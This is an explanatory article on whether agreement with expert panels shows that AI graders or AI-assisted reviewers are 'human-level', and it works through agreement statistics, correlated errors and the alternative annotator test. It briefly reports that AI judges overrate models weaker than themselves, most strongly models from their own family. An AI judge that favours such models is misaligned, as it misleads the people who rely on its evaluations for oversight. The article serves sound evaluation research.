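# Expert-to-Expert Agreement as the Human-Level Benchmark for AI-Assisted Judges

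## What is compared when an AI-assisted judge is measured against experts

Expert-to-expert agreement is the rate at which one qualified person's verdicts match another's on the same work. Researchers use it as a benchmark for AI systems that grade, review or diagnose. If a system agrees with a panel of experts about as well as the experts agree with one another, its developers will often call it "human-level". The benchmark is convenient because it needs no answer key. Multiple-choice exams have one, but research reports, legal essays and diagnoses from incomplete records usually don't, so somebody has to judge them, and the people best qualified to do so disagree.

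Experts can disagree by a lot. In *Skill-Augmented AI Agents for Medical Research Analysis* (2026), two experts rated analyses that AI agents had produced, some with an add-on being tested and some without. Analyses produced with the add-on scored 0.39 points higher on overall quality, while the two experts' ratings of the same analysis differed by 0.67 points on average. The sample was small, but when experts differ this much, it makes little sense to require an automated grader to match a single correct score. A more modest requirement is that its scores differ from the experts' scores by no more than the experts' scores differ from each other.

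The question matters most where AI systems do work that people cannot easily check. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, UK AI Security Institute, 2026) places research tasks on a spectrum from crisp to fuzzy. Experts reliably agree on whether someone has completed a crisp task, such as proving a theorem. On a fuzzy task, such as deciding what a paper's results imply, reasonable experts may disagree. On some fuzzy tasks, human judgement is also systematically flawed, and reviewers tend to miss the same things. Bowkis and colleagues expect the errors that remain after an AI system is trained on human approval to be the ones reviewers miss. If AI is to carry out a growing share of safety research, someone has to judge the output, probably with AI help, and someone else has to decide whether that judge is good enough.

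One experimental design for this problem is sandwiching, which Ajeya Cotra proposed in *the case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021). It places a model between two groups of people, one less capable than the model at some task and one more capable. The less capable group works with the model and tries to reproduce the more capable group's judgments without their help. The experts only evaluate the result at the end. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) still uses these three roles and measures success by the gap between what non-expert and expert supervision achieve.

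Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) tested a simplified version of the design in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*. On difficult exam questions, non-experts alone got 57% right, the model at its best got 66%, and non-experts consulting the model got 75%, compared with a published estimate of 90% for experts. These figures measure accuracy because the researchers used an answer key instead of experts. The full design has no key, and Bowman and colleagues treat the experts' evaluation as an upper bound on the quality of supervision. This is reasonable as long as the experts are better than everyone else in the experiment. Cotra had already asked what to do once a model outperforms all humans at a fuzzy task and no better reference exists, and was "very unsure" of the answer.

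### Assisted people and automated judges

An "AI-assisted judge" can be either a person who consults an AI system before giving a verdict or an AI system that grades alone (an automated judge). Most published agreement figures are for automated judges. They do not carry over to people assisted by AI, who may ignore good advice or accept bad advice.

*EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) tested both an AI judge alone and experts assisted by it. Twelve experts scored 12 teaching videos on ten dimensions, first blind and then with the AI's scores and reasons in view. The AI alone was off by 0.85 points on average from the experts' blind consensus (the mean of their scores without the highest and lowest), and the median expert was off by 0.87. With assistance, the experts' average error fell from 0.87 to 0.73, but this was measured against a different reference, which a researcher had settled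 after reading, among other things, the AI's commentary. An expert who moved towards the AI could therefore come closer to that reference simply because the AI had influenced both the expert and the reference. For this reason, Dong and colleagues use the AI-free consensus as the main reference for the automated judge.

Other results for assisted people are mixed. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes two studies in which giving human judges structured help was no better overall than having them consult the model. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026), a review of such work, cites a critique-writing model, CriticGPT, that improved people's individual performance, but the human-AI team did not outperform the model alone.

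### Leaving out one expert at a time

Scoring an expert against a panel that includes that expert is unfair to the judge, since the expert's own verdict is part of the reference. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) describes a leave-one-expert-out comparison that avoids this by removing each expert in turn and scoring both that expert and the judge against the remaining experts.

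Here is an invented case in which three experts and a judge each accept or reject five research reports.

| Report | Expert A | Expert B | Expert C | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | accept | accept | accept | accept |
| 2 | accept | accept | reject | accept |
| 3 | reject | reject | accept | reject |
| 4 | accept | reject | reject | reject |
| 5 | reject | reject | reject | accept |

Take out expert A. A's verdicts match B's on four reports and C's on two, which makes 6 matches out of a possible 10. The judge also matches B on four and C on two, so the two are level. The other rounds go the same way:

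| Expert removed | Reference | Removed expert's matches | Judge's matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B and C | 6 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| B | A and C | 7 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| C | A and B | 5 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Average | | 60% | 60% |

By this comparison, the judge is exactly as good as the average expert. In a variant, *DeepSurvey* (2026) replaces one expert with the automated judge and recalculates the agreement of the whole group. It then repeats the calculation with an evaluator that answers at random, which gives a floor as well as a benchmark.

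The comparison is fair only if the judge and the removed expert are scored against the same reference. Suppose someone instead scores the judge against the majority vote of all three experts. The judge matches the vote on four of five reports, or 80%, which looks clearly better than the experts' 60%, even though no verdict has changed. A majority vote cancels out much of what is peculiar to each expert, so almost any sensible judge will agree with it more than with the individual experts.

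The effect appears in real data. In *A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan* (2026), four people labelled 168 images. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, an automated judge scored between 0.53 and 0.58 against each person and 0.73 against their majority, while pairs of humans averaged 0.53. In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) compared two automated judges with the mean of two clinically trained raters. They warned that higher agreement with that mean than the raters had with each other does not mean that the judges outperformed them.

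Other papers make this comparison less carefully. *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026) compares a judge's correlation with the mean of 16 experts to the average correlation between two single experts, 0.158, and concludes that the judge is more consistent. But if every pair of experts correlated at 0.158, any one of them would have a correlation of about 0.34 with the mean of the other fifteen, and the judge's correlation would have to exceed that figure to support the conclusion.

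*An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) has a milder mismatch. Its automated grader scored 0.930 against the majority of three physicians. The physicians averaged 0.904 when each was compared with the other two, with a fourth physician deciding when those two disagreed. The two references are probably very similar, but the grader's lead of 0.026 is small enough for the difference between them to matter.

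Comparing single raters with single raters avoids the problem. *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2025) argues for doing so because chance agreement then affects both sides in the same way. *The Alien Space of Science* (2026) does this with only ten pairs of AI-written research reports. The judge agreed with an individual expert 68% of the time, with an interval of 54% to 80%, and two experts agreed with each other 58% of the time.

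### Four ways to count agreement

Percent agreement is the share of items on which two verdicts match. It is misleading when most items get the same verdict. Suppose two experts review 100 reports and each rejects five, but both reject only two of the same reports. They agree on 94 reports. An automated judge that accepts every report without reading it agrees with each expert on 95, so its agreement with either expert is higher than the experts' agreement with each other.

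Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It is (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e), where P_o is the observed agreement and P_e is the agreement expected if both raters kept their overall acceptance rates but assigned verdicts at random. For the two experts, P_e is 0.905 and kappa is 0.37. For the judge that accepts everything, P_e is 0.95, the same as its observed agreement, so kappa is 0. Zhao and colleagues report a less extreme case. Their grader matched the physicians on 97.5% of judgments about clinical calculation and 98.0% of those about critical errors. Kappa was 0.94 for calculation but only 0.81 for critical errors, which were rare.

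Macro-F1 deals with the same problem by scoring each verdict separately. The score for "reject" is twice the number of rejections that judge and reference share, divided by that doubled number plus the number of cases where only one of them rejected. The score for "accept" is calculated the same way, and macro-F1 is the average of the two, so a rare verdict counts as much as a common one. The two experts in the example score 0.68, and the judge that accepts everything scores 0.49.

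Correlation asks whether two sets of scores rise and fall together, and takes no notice of a constant gap between them. Han, Titericz Junior and colleagues (2025), in *Judge's Verdict*, illustrate this with a hypothetical judge that always marks 0.3 points too low: its correlation with the human scores is 0.95 and its kappa only 0.45. In their own test of 54 automated judges, 36 passed the correlation threshold and 27 of those also passed a check based on kappa. (The judges there had reference answers to compare against, which makes the task more crisp than most in this field.)

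On graded scales, how well a judge appears to agree with experts can depend on the measure used. In *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026), a judge using a five-level scale gave the same score as the experts on only 66.7% of items. Its weighted kappa, which penalises small disagreements less than large ones, was 0.84, because 98.5% of its scores were within one level of the experts'.

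Raw agreement can also be high when Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of kappa for larger groups, is low. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), at least two of three experts gave the same answer to 92% of multiple-choice questions, but alpha was 0.34. The paper treats the low alpha as inconsistent with the broader trend in the data. The 92% is at least as suspect, because at least two of three raters always agree on a yes-or-no question.

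### Matching, replacing and outperforming

"Human-level" can stand for any of three claims, and they need different evidence.

The weakest claim is that the judge matches the panel's consensus verdict. The hypothetical judge does so on four reports out of five. Anyone who would otherwise have convened the panel learns how often the judge would have given the same answer, but not whether the panel was right.

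A stronger claim is that the judge could replace one expert. Testing it requires the leave-one-expert-out comparison, in which the judge and the omitted expert are each compared with the same remaining experts. The result may depend on which expert is omitted. The invented judge would be better than C but worse than B. Five reports are too few to settle the question, which is why Calderon and colleagues turn the claim into a statistical test.

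The claim that a judge is more accurate than an expert is different because it depends on the correct verdict for each report, which neither table gives. Suppose the majority was right about reports 1 to 4. If report 5 deserved rejection, the judge was right about four of the five reports, the same as the experts' average. If report 5 was sound and all three experts misjudged it because its method was unfamiliar, the judge was right about all five and the experts averaged three. In both cases, the judge agrees with the experts 60% of the time, and the experts agree with one another 60% of the time. If the judge had also rejected report 5, its agreement with the experts would have risen to 80%, but in the second case its accuracy would have fallen to four out of five.

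The lone dissents on reports 2, 3 and 4 are independent errors. In each case, one expert makes a mistake for reasons that do not affect the others, and the majority corrects it. A wrong rejection of report 5 would be a shared error, and adding more experts with the same training would probably only make the panel look more certain of it.

High agreement is ambiguous too. Han and colleagues found four automated judges that agreed with the human annotators more closely than the annotators typically agreed with one another. They call these judges "super-consistent" and leave open whether they are more reliable or tend to oversimplify hard cases.

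## A simulated panel where the right answers are known

Many researchers in language processing have treated expert-to-expert agreement as an upper limit on how well a program can perform. They reasoned that if people agree on only 75% of items, a program should not be expected to do better. Boguslav and Cohen, in *Inter-Annotator Agreement and the Upper Limit on Machine Performance* (2017), found six papers that stated this outright, none of which cited evidence. A professional literature search service could not find a source either. If this belief were true, a judge that matched the experts' level of agreement could not improve further.

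Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, tested the belief with a simulation. Because the researchers wrote the rule that generated the verdicts, they knew the best answer to every item. Each item was a single number, x, drawn from a bell curve centred on zero. Two simulated annotators labelled it 1 or 0, and the probability of a 1 was 1/(1 + e^−x). An item at x = 2 got a 1 about 88% of the time, and one at x = 0 got a 1 half the time. Both annotators followed the same rule, but each made a separate random draw, so they often disagreed by chance.

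Both annotators labelled the same 100 test items. They also split 1,000 training items between them, and a simple statistical model learned from those labels. Over 100 runs, the model averaged an F1 of 0.67 against the annotators, and the annotators averaged 0.58 against each other. F1 here is the score for the label 1, one of the per-verdict scores that go into macro-F1. Kappa was about 0.35 between the model and the annotators, and 0.16 between the two annotators.

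The model did better because it was consistent. An annotator who sees an item with a 70% chance of a 1 will answer 0 three times in ten, whereas the model gives the more probable label every time. If the more probable label is correct, the rule implies that each annotator is right on about 67% of items. A perfect judge would then have an F1 of about 0.67 too, so this model had almost no room to improve.

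Real annotators do not share one rule, and real models do not learn it exactly, so the second experiment added four complications:

- The annotators could have different thresholds, with one readier to answer 1 than the other.
- They could be more consistent than in the first experiment.
- Their labels could depend on a second variable that the model never saw.
- The model could choose its labels at random, in proportion to their probabilities, as the annotators did.

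Richie and colleagues ran each of the 54 combinations 400 times, and the model's average was higher than the annotators' in 46 of them. The hidden variable influenced the annotators in all eight exceptions. In seven of these, the model also chose its labels at random. In the eighth, the hidden variable had its largest influence, and the annotators were very consistent and had the same threshold, so they could agree using information that the model lacked. The model's average was still higher in the combination that Richie and colleagues consider realistic, which had a kappa of 0.61 between annotators, slightly different thresholds and a weak hidden variable.

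The model's lead was larger when the annotators' thresholds were further apart, because the model learned a threshold between them. That part of the lead has little to do with accuracy. If one examiner is lenient and another is strict, a judge halfway between them will agree with each of them more than they agree with each other, whichever examiner is right.

Some real automated systems had already scored higher than the agreement between human annotators, the supposed ceiling. From an initial set of around 100 papers, Boguslav and Cohen found six that reported a total of 20 such systems, for tasks such as finding medical terms in clinical notes and detecting deception. The systems' median score was 0.836, compared with a median agreement of 0.75 between annotators. The search was designed to find such counterexamples, so it does not show how common they are. When Boguslav and Cohen added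 the systems that had not beaten the annotators, the median system score fell to 0.64.

*TASTE* (2026), a dataset of designers' preferences between AI-generated graphics, still gives 0.741 as the "natural upper bound" for a model. That is the rate at which a single rater matches the panel's majority, but a model that always predicted the majority correctly would score 1.

### How much headroom agreement leaves

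The simulation's result follows from simple algebra. Suppose each expert answers a yes-or-no question correctly with probability p, and their errors are independent. Two experts agree when both are right, with probability p², or both are wrong, with probability (1−p)². A perfect judge agrees with an expert whenever that expert is right, which has probability p. At p = 0.8, the experts agree with each other 68% of the time and with the perfect judge 80% of the time. If a judge has only matched the experts' 68%, its agreement with them can still rise by 12 points.

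A judge of accuracy q whose errors are also independent agrees with an expert of accuracy p at a rate of qp + (1−q)(1−p). This equals (1−p) + q(2p−1), so each extra point of judge accuracy adds 2p−1 points of agreement, or only 0.6 points when p = 0.8.

| Accuracy of each expert | Agreement between two experts | Agreement of a perfect judge with one expert | Agreement gained per point of accuracy |
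|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 52% | 60% | 0.2 |
| 75% | 62.5% | 75% | 0.5 |
| 80% | 68% | 80% | 0.6 |
| 95% | 90.5% | 95% | 0.9 |

The headroom above the experts' own level is (1−p)(2p−1), which is never more than 12.5 points. It is small when experts are weak, because their verdicts are mostly noise, and when they are strong, because they make few mistakes to improve on. This limited headroom makes better judges hard to detect in small studies. With 100 items, chance typically moves an agreement rate of 70% by four or five points, while a judge that improved from 80% to 85% accuracy would gain three points of agreement.

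One can also estimate accuracy from agreement. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026), three experts agreed with each other on 92.6% of annotations, and an automated pipeline agreed with them on 95.7%. If these were yes-or-no verdicts with independent errors, the experts would be right about 96% of the time and the pipeline more than 99%. But a less accurate pipeline that repeated some of the experts' mistakes could produce the same figures. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (2021) derives bounds on accuracy from agreement under explicit assumptions about shared mistakes.

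With more experts, the reference can be a majority vote. If there are four experts with p = 0.8, each can be compared with the majority of the other three, which is right 89.6% of the time (0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2). The remaining expert matches that majority 73.8% of the time, including when both are wrong. A perfect judge matches it 89.6% of the time, so the headroom has grown from 12 points to almost 16. A judge that copied the majority would be right on only 89.6% of items, but it would match the majority 100% of the time and outscore the perfect judge by repeating the majority's mistakes. Calderon and colleagues prove more generally that a majority vote is the best-scoring judge.

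### When the experts make the same mistakes

The simulated annotators make most of their mistakes on the same hard items, where x is close to zero, so they agree more often than the formula above predicts. For annotators who are right on 67% of items, the formula gives about 56% agreement, but the simulation's rule implies about 59%. Real experts' errors can overlap much more, because the experts may have learned from the same textbooks or rely on the same outdated finding.

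Suppose all the experts are wrong on the same 10% of items. On the rest, each is right 90% of the time, and their errors are independent. Any two experts agree on all of the first group and on 82% of the second (0.9² + 0.1²), or 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.82 = 83.8% of all items. A perfect judge disagrees with every expert on the first group and agrees with each of them on 90% of the second, or 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of all items. The perfect judge therefore scores slightly lower on agreement than the experts do, although each expert is right on only 81% of items.

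To find the tipping point, let s be the share of items on which all the experts are wrong. The perfect judge and the experts score the same when

s + 0.82(1−s) = 0.9(1−s),

which gives s = 0.08/1.08, or about 7.4%. If the experts share errors on more than 7.4% of items, a perfect judge fails to match their agreement with each other.

The tipping point depends on how accurate the experts are on the remaining items. It is 10.7% if they are right 80% of the time on those items, but just under 1% if they are right 99% of the time. A careful panel with a small blind spot can therefore be the hardest for a better judge to beat. Its members rarely make independent errors, so the judge has few chances to make up for the points it loses on the errors they share.

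Adding more experts does not help much. In the example with 90% accuracy, comparing each expert with the majority of three others raises the tipping point from 7.4% to 8.6%, and an unlimited number of experts would raise it only to 9.1%.

Experts who agree on most items can still be wrong about some of those items. *From Annotator Agreement to Noise Models* (Beigman Klebanov and Beigman, 2009) assumes that annotators always agree on easy items and flip a coin on hard ones. If two annotators agree on 900 of 1,000 items, kappa is 0.8, which most researchers would accept. But the 100 disagreements imply that a similar number of coin flips happened to match. At 95% confidence, up to 125 of the 900 agreements could be accidental. Accidental agreement becomes rare with more annotators. If five annotators all agree on 660 of 1,000 items, at most about 5% of those agreements are accidental, even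 though kappa would be only about 0.64. The model does not account for agreement caused by a shared misconception.

Whether experts can all be wrong depends on the task, and *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels* (Resnick, Kong and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two kinds. For some tasks, such as rating jokes, people's opinions are all there is to get right. The sensible score is then the judge's average agreement with individual raters, and a judge gains nothing by departing from what most people think. Other tasks, such as deciding whether a scan shows a tumour, have a correct answer that doesn't depend on opinion. If nobody can establish that answer for the test items, Resnick and colleagues find no theoretically justified way to use a panel in its place. They also construct cases in which a single rater ranks two systems correctly and a panel of three ranks them the wrong way round.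 Many tasks in this field have elements of both kinds. The quality of a legal essay may be partly a matter of taste, but the essay can also misstate a rule.

### When the judge shares the experts' errors

A judge that shares the experts' mistakes gains points, just as the perfect judge lost points for not sharing them. The next table uses the same panel, whose members are all wrong on the same 10% of items and are each right 90% of the time on the rest.

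| Judge | Where all experts are wrong | On the other items | Accuracy | Agreement with one expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another expert | always wrong | 90% right | 81% | 83.8% |
| Careful judge with the same blind spot | always wrong | always right | 90% | 91.0% |
| Judge without the blind spot | 90% right | 90% right | 90% | 74.8% |
| Perfect judge | always right | always right | 100% | 81.0% |

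The two judges in the middle rows are equally accurate, but their agreement scores differ by more than 16 points. The judge without the blind spot is nine points more accurate than an expert, but appears nine points worse when measured by agreement.

Resnick and colleagues give a similar example. If human labels are right on 90% of items, a perfect classifier agrees with them 90% of the time. A classifier that is right on only 80% of items can get the same score by repeating all the labels' errors and making an equal number of its own. The score does not show which classifier is better without an assumption about how a classifier's errors overlap with the labels' errors. Resnick and colleagues doubt that it is safe to assume these errors are unrelated.

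Automated judges are especially likely to share errors with the panel if they have learned from experts' verdicts. They also share errors with each other. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten AI judges, and estimated that the ten provide about as much information as 3.5 independent judges. The usual formula for correlated samples, n/(1 + (n−1)ρ) for n judges with correlation ρ, gives the same estimate and implies that no number of such judges would provide as much information as five independent ones. The dependence was stronger among the most accurate models, including models from different companies.

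A judge can also share errors with the systems it evaluates. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that AI judges overstated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, because a judge marks a wrong answer as correct if it would have given the same answer. The effect was strongest for models from the judge's own company or family.

### When the experts use AI tools

Experts can also acquire shared errors from a tool. Suppose that the members of a panel are each right 80% of the time, with independent errors, so any two of them agree on 68% of items. They then start to consult the same AI system, which misleads all of them on 10% of items and helps each of them to be right 90% of the time on the rest. Their accuracy rises only to 81%, but their agreement rises to 83.8%. A perfect judge, who agrees with each expert as often as that expert is right, goes from 12 points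 above the experts' agreement with one another to almost three points below it.

Experiments with people assisted by AI suggest this is a real risk. In *AI assistance for fetal ultrasound interpretation in a multi-reader study* (2026), assistance raised a measure of agreement between readers from 0.26 to 0.72. Some of that rise may come from readers moving towards the right answer, but the rise alone does not show how much, because wrong advice can also produce agreement. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 82% to 46% among very experienced radiologists and from 80% to 20% among inexperienced ones.

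The influence was weaker in a randomized trial, *Effects of a Differential Diagnosis List of Artificial Intelligence on Differential Diagnoses* (2021). Physicians who saw an AI system's list of possible diagnoses gave diagnoses from that list 70% of the time, compared with 55% for those who did not see it. When the AI was wrong, 56% of the assisted physicians' diagnoses still matched its list. The tool did not cause all of these matches, since unassisted physicians often had the same ideas. But whatever the cause, a benchmark based on a panel of these physicians would give an automated judge credit for making the same mistakes.

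The reward is largest when the judge and the tool are the same model. Expert annotators in *The LLM Effect* (2024) agreed with a model 44% of the time when they worked alone and 72% of the time when they saw its suggestions. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) tested 410 crowd workers on subjective tasks. A model's F1 on some labels was as much as 0.56 higher when it was evaluated against labels from workers who had seen AI suggestions than against labels from unassisted workers. Dong and colleagues avoid this problem by using a consensus reached without AI.

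### Ratings instead of verdicts

Something similar holds when experts give scores instead of yes-or-no verdicts. Uto (2026), in *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?*, uses classical test theory, which treats each score as the sum of a true score and a random error. If the errors are independent and equally large for all experts, the correlation between two experts, r, is the share of the variance in one expert's scores that comes from the true scores:

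r = (variance of true scores) / (variance of true scores + variance of errors).

A perfect judge gives the true scores. Its correlation with one expert is the covariance between the true scores and the expert's scores, divided by the product of their standard deviations. That covariance equals the variance of the true scores, so the correlation is √r, where r is the correlation between two experts. A perfect judge therefore correlates at 0.71 with each expert when experts correlate at 0.5 with each other, and at 0.5 when they correlate at 0.25.

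*Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (Uehara, 2026) provides a check on real data. About 80 trained raters scored the fluency of the same recordings of people speaking English, and pairs of raters had an average correlation of 0.39. The mean of 80 ratings contains very little random error, so it can stand in for the true score. One rater's correlation with that mean should therefore be about √0.39, or 0.63, and Uehara measured 0.62. The automated scorer reached 0.82, better than 81% of the individual raters.

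"True score" is a misleading name, however, because in Uto's model it means the average score that the whole population of raters would give. If all of them overrate long essays, that preference is part of the true score, and a "perfect" judge has to overrate long essays too. Likewise, Uehara's 0.82 shows that the scorer reproduces the raters' average opinion very well, which may or may not be the same as measuring fluency.

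Suppose instead that 40% of the variance in each expert's scores reflects actual quality, 30% reflects a bias common to all the experts, and 30% is independent error. The experts' scores would then correlate with each other at 0.70. A judge that measured actual quality perfectly would correlate with each expert at √0.40, or 0.63, so it would appear worse than another expert. Uto warns that if raters share a bias, the real ceiling for an ideal grader may be lower than the formulas suggest.

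### Unequal references

These calculations all use the same reference for the judge and the experts. The formulas also give the size of the bias that results when researchers score the judge against a larger group than they use for each expert.

The mean of k experts has reliability R = kr/(1 + (k−1)r), where reliability is again the share of variance that comes from true scores. A judge that is exactly as good as one expert and makes independent errors has a correlation of √(rR) with that mean. With three experts and r = 0.5, R is 0.75 and the judge's correlation is 0.61. An expert compared with the mean of the other two has a correlation of only 0.58, because R falls to 0.67. The judge therefore appears better by 0.03 even though it is only as good as the expert. If researchers instead compare the judge's 0.61 with the correlation between two single experts, 0.50, the false advantage grows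 to 0.11.

Yes-or-no verdicts have the same problem. If the judge and each expert are right 80% of the time (p = 0.8), the judge matches the majority of three experts 73.8% of the time, while two experts match each other 68% of the time.

In practice, the mistake can reverse a conclusion. On a collection of essays by learners of English, Uto found an average weighted kappa of 0.50 between two human raters. A grader built on BERT, an older language model, reached 0.54 against the mean of the two raters. Although 0.54 is higher than 0.50, the grader was worse than a human rater, because a grader with as much error as one human rater would reach 0.58 against that mean. A perfect grader would reach 0.82. The 20 systems that Boguslav and Cohen collected need a similar check. In one competition on clinical notes, many systems matched or exceeded the agreement between two annotators, but only a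 few exceeded the agreement between an annotator and the adjudicator who settled the final labels.

Hill, Reichart and Korhonen (2015) report two measures of human agreement on *SimLex-999*, their test of how well programs judge similarity between words. Two raters' scores correlate at 0.67 on average, and one rater's scores correlate with the mean of all the others at 0.78. Hill et al. suggest that the second figure may be the fairer comparison for a program. One system on their list reached 0.76, between the two figures.

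The bias can also favour the experts. *TASTE* describes its figure of 0.741 as a single rater's accuracy against the other four, but the formula includes each rater's own vote in the majority. When five raters split three to two, the formula counts three of them as matching the majority. Excluding each rater's own vote would leave those three each compared with a two-to-two tie, and the other two each compared with a three-to-one majority against them.

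Models and humans must also be compared on the same items. *ReactionBench* (2026), which tests how well models predict people's reactions to videos, makes its leave-one-out comparison on identical items. In one case, the model scored 0.597, close to the overall human score of about 0.607, but humans scored 0.772 on the items where the comparison was possible.

When everyone is scored against the same reference, researchers can also compare a judge with groups of experts. Resnick and colleagues call the size of the group that a system can match its "rater equivalence". They estimated that a program that detects personal attacks in Wikipedia comments was equivalent to 7.6 human raters after calibration, with a wide margin of error. The program's developers had found that it did better than groups of three raters but worse than groups of five. They had used a different sample of comments and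 taken the majority vote of ten raters as the reference.

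## The alternative annotator test: can a judge replace one expert?

A judge's agreement with a panel rarely equals the experts' agreement with each other, so someone has to decide how close is close enough. Papers often leave this to the reader. *DeepSurvey*, for example, reports a kappa of 0.646 between its automated judge and human experts, compared with 0.696 between the experts, and describes the judge as approaching human agreement. The alternative annotator test, which Calderon and colleagues proposed in 2025, turns the leave-one-expert-out comparison into a yes-or-no answer. They designed the test for automated judges, and its results concern such judges, but the same procedure would work for people assisted by AI.

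### From alignment scores to a winning rate

The test needs at least three experts who have judged the same items. Calderon and colleagues recommend 50 to 100 items. The procedure has five steps:

1. Remove one expert. For each item, give the judge and the removed expert an alignment score. For verdicts such as accept or reject, this is the share of the remaining experts who gave the same verdict. For numerical ratings, it is the root-mean-square distance from the remaining experts' ratings, with a minus sign so that higher is better.
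2. Calculate two advantage probabilities. The judge's, ρ_f, is the share of items on which its alignment score is at least as high as the removed expert's. The expert's, ρ_h, is the share on which the expert's score is at least as high as the judge's. Ties count for both.
3. Test the hypothesis that ρ_f ≤ ρ_h − ε, normally with a paired t-test. The allowance ε makes the test easier for the judge, because AI labels are cheaper and faster than an expert's. If the data reject the hypothesis, the judge has beaten that expert.
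4. Do the same for every expert and correct for the number of tests. The tests also depend on one another, since each expert's verdicts help to form the reference for the others. The correction (the Benjamini–Yekutieli procedure) allows for this and limits the expected share of false wins to 5%.
5. Divide the number of experts the judge has beaten by the number of experts. The judge passes if this winning rate, ω, is at least 0.5.

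The invented case of three experts and five research reports shows how the counting works. With expert A removed, the judge and A have the same alignment score on reports 1, 2 and 3. The judge scores higher on report 4, which B and C rejected and A accepted. A scores higher on report 5, which only the judge accepted.

| Expert removed | Judge ahead | Tied | Expert ahead | ρ_f | ρ_h |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
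| A | 1 | 3 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| B | 0 | 4 | 1 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.6 |

Calderon and colleagues rank judges by the average of ρ_f over all the experts. They interpret that average as the probability that a judge's verdict is as good as or better than a randomly chosen expert's, where "good" means close to the other experts. The judge's average of 0.8 in the table is less impressive than it sounds, because ties inflate the figure and the experts also average 0.8 against the judge.

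### How much the allowance permits

Calderon and colleagues suggest an ε of 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for trained annotators such as students, and 0.1 for crowd workers. The values differ partly because a judge saves a project more money when it replaces people whose time costs more. The test is therefore most lenient toward the judge where the human work is most skilled.

In a simulation of the test, experts and judges chose among four labels. Each gave the right label except for a set share of the time, called the noise level here, when the label was drawn at random. A judge as noisy as the experts passed at ε = 0.2 with fewer than 50 items, but did not pass when ε was below 0.1. At ε = 0, a judge passed only if its noise level was more than 0.3 below the experts'.

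This is roughly what the arithmetic implies. Suppose a judge and an expert are each ahead on five of 50 items and tied on the other 40. The difference between their advantage probabilities is zero, with a standard error of about 0.06. An allowance of 0.2 is about three standard errors, so the judge beats the expert easily. An allowance of 0.05 is less than one standard error, so the judge would need more than 200 items to win, even without the correction for multiple tests.

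The choice of ε mattered just as much on real data. Calderon and colleagues varied it for four models on ten datasets. Every model failed on all but one of the datasets when ε was below 0.05, and nearly every model passed on nearly every dataset when ε was above 0.3.

It helps to translate ε into accuracy. With three experts, yes-or-no verdicts and independent errors, an expert's lead over the judge in advantage probability is the same as the expert's lead in agreement. If each expert is right with probability p, a point of accuracy is worth 2p − 1 points of agreement, so an expert leads a judge of accuracy q by

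ρ_h − ρ_f = (2p − 1)(p − q).

At p = 0.8, an allowance of 0.2 covers a shortfall of 33 percentage points in accuracy. A judge that flipped a coin would trail each expert by only 0.18, so it would probably pass given a few thousand items. At p = 0.95, the same allowance covers 22 points, which puts the borderline at about 73% accuracy. Calderon and colleagues advise using a smaller ε when the experts agree poorly, and always reporting how well they agree. With ε = 0.1 and p = 0.8, the borderline rises to 63%. Even so, a judge can pass while being a good deal less accurate than the expert it replaces.

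### Ten datasets and a set of law exams

Calderon and colleagues tested six models on ten datasets. The models were two versions each of Gemini 1.5 and GPT-4o, plus small Llama and Mistral models. Much stronger models have since replaced them. Without examples in the prompt, at least one model passed on eight datasets, including ones on restaurant reviews, climate news and images of skin lesions. No model passed on MT-Bench, where experts pick the better of two chatbot conversations, or on SummEval, where they rate summaries of news articles. With four examples in the prompt, two models passed on SummEval, but still none passed on MT-Bench.

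A judge's raw agreement with the majority did not reliably predict whether it passed. GPT-4o matched the majority on 68% of MT-Bench items but beat none of the three experts. On WAX, a dataset in which crowd workers sort pairs of words into 16 kinds of association, it matched the majority on 38% of items and passed. The crowd workers agreed with each other 33% of the time, so their performance was easier to equal. In the simulations, unreliable annotators and many categories also made passing easier, because the judge and the removed annotator often matched nobody and tied.

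Ties also make the test easier to pass when one verdict dominates. On SummEval's "consistency" scale, the experts gave the top mark 89% of the time. The Mistral model gave it 97% of the time and passed on that scale, although its scores correlated at only 0.10 with the experts'. Calderon and colleagues acknowledge that a judge that always gave the top mark would pass, and offer a version that gives more weight to items with rare verdicts.

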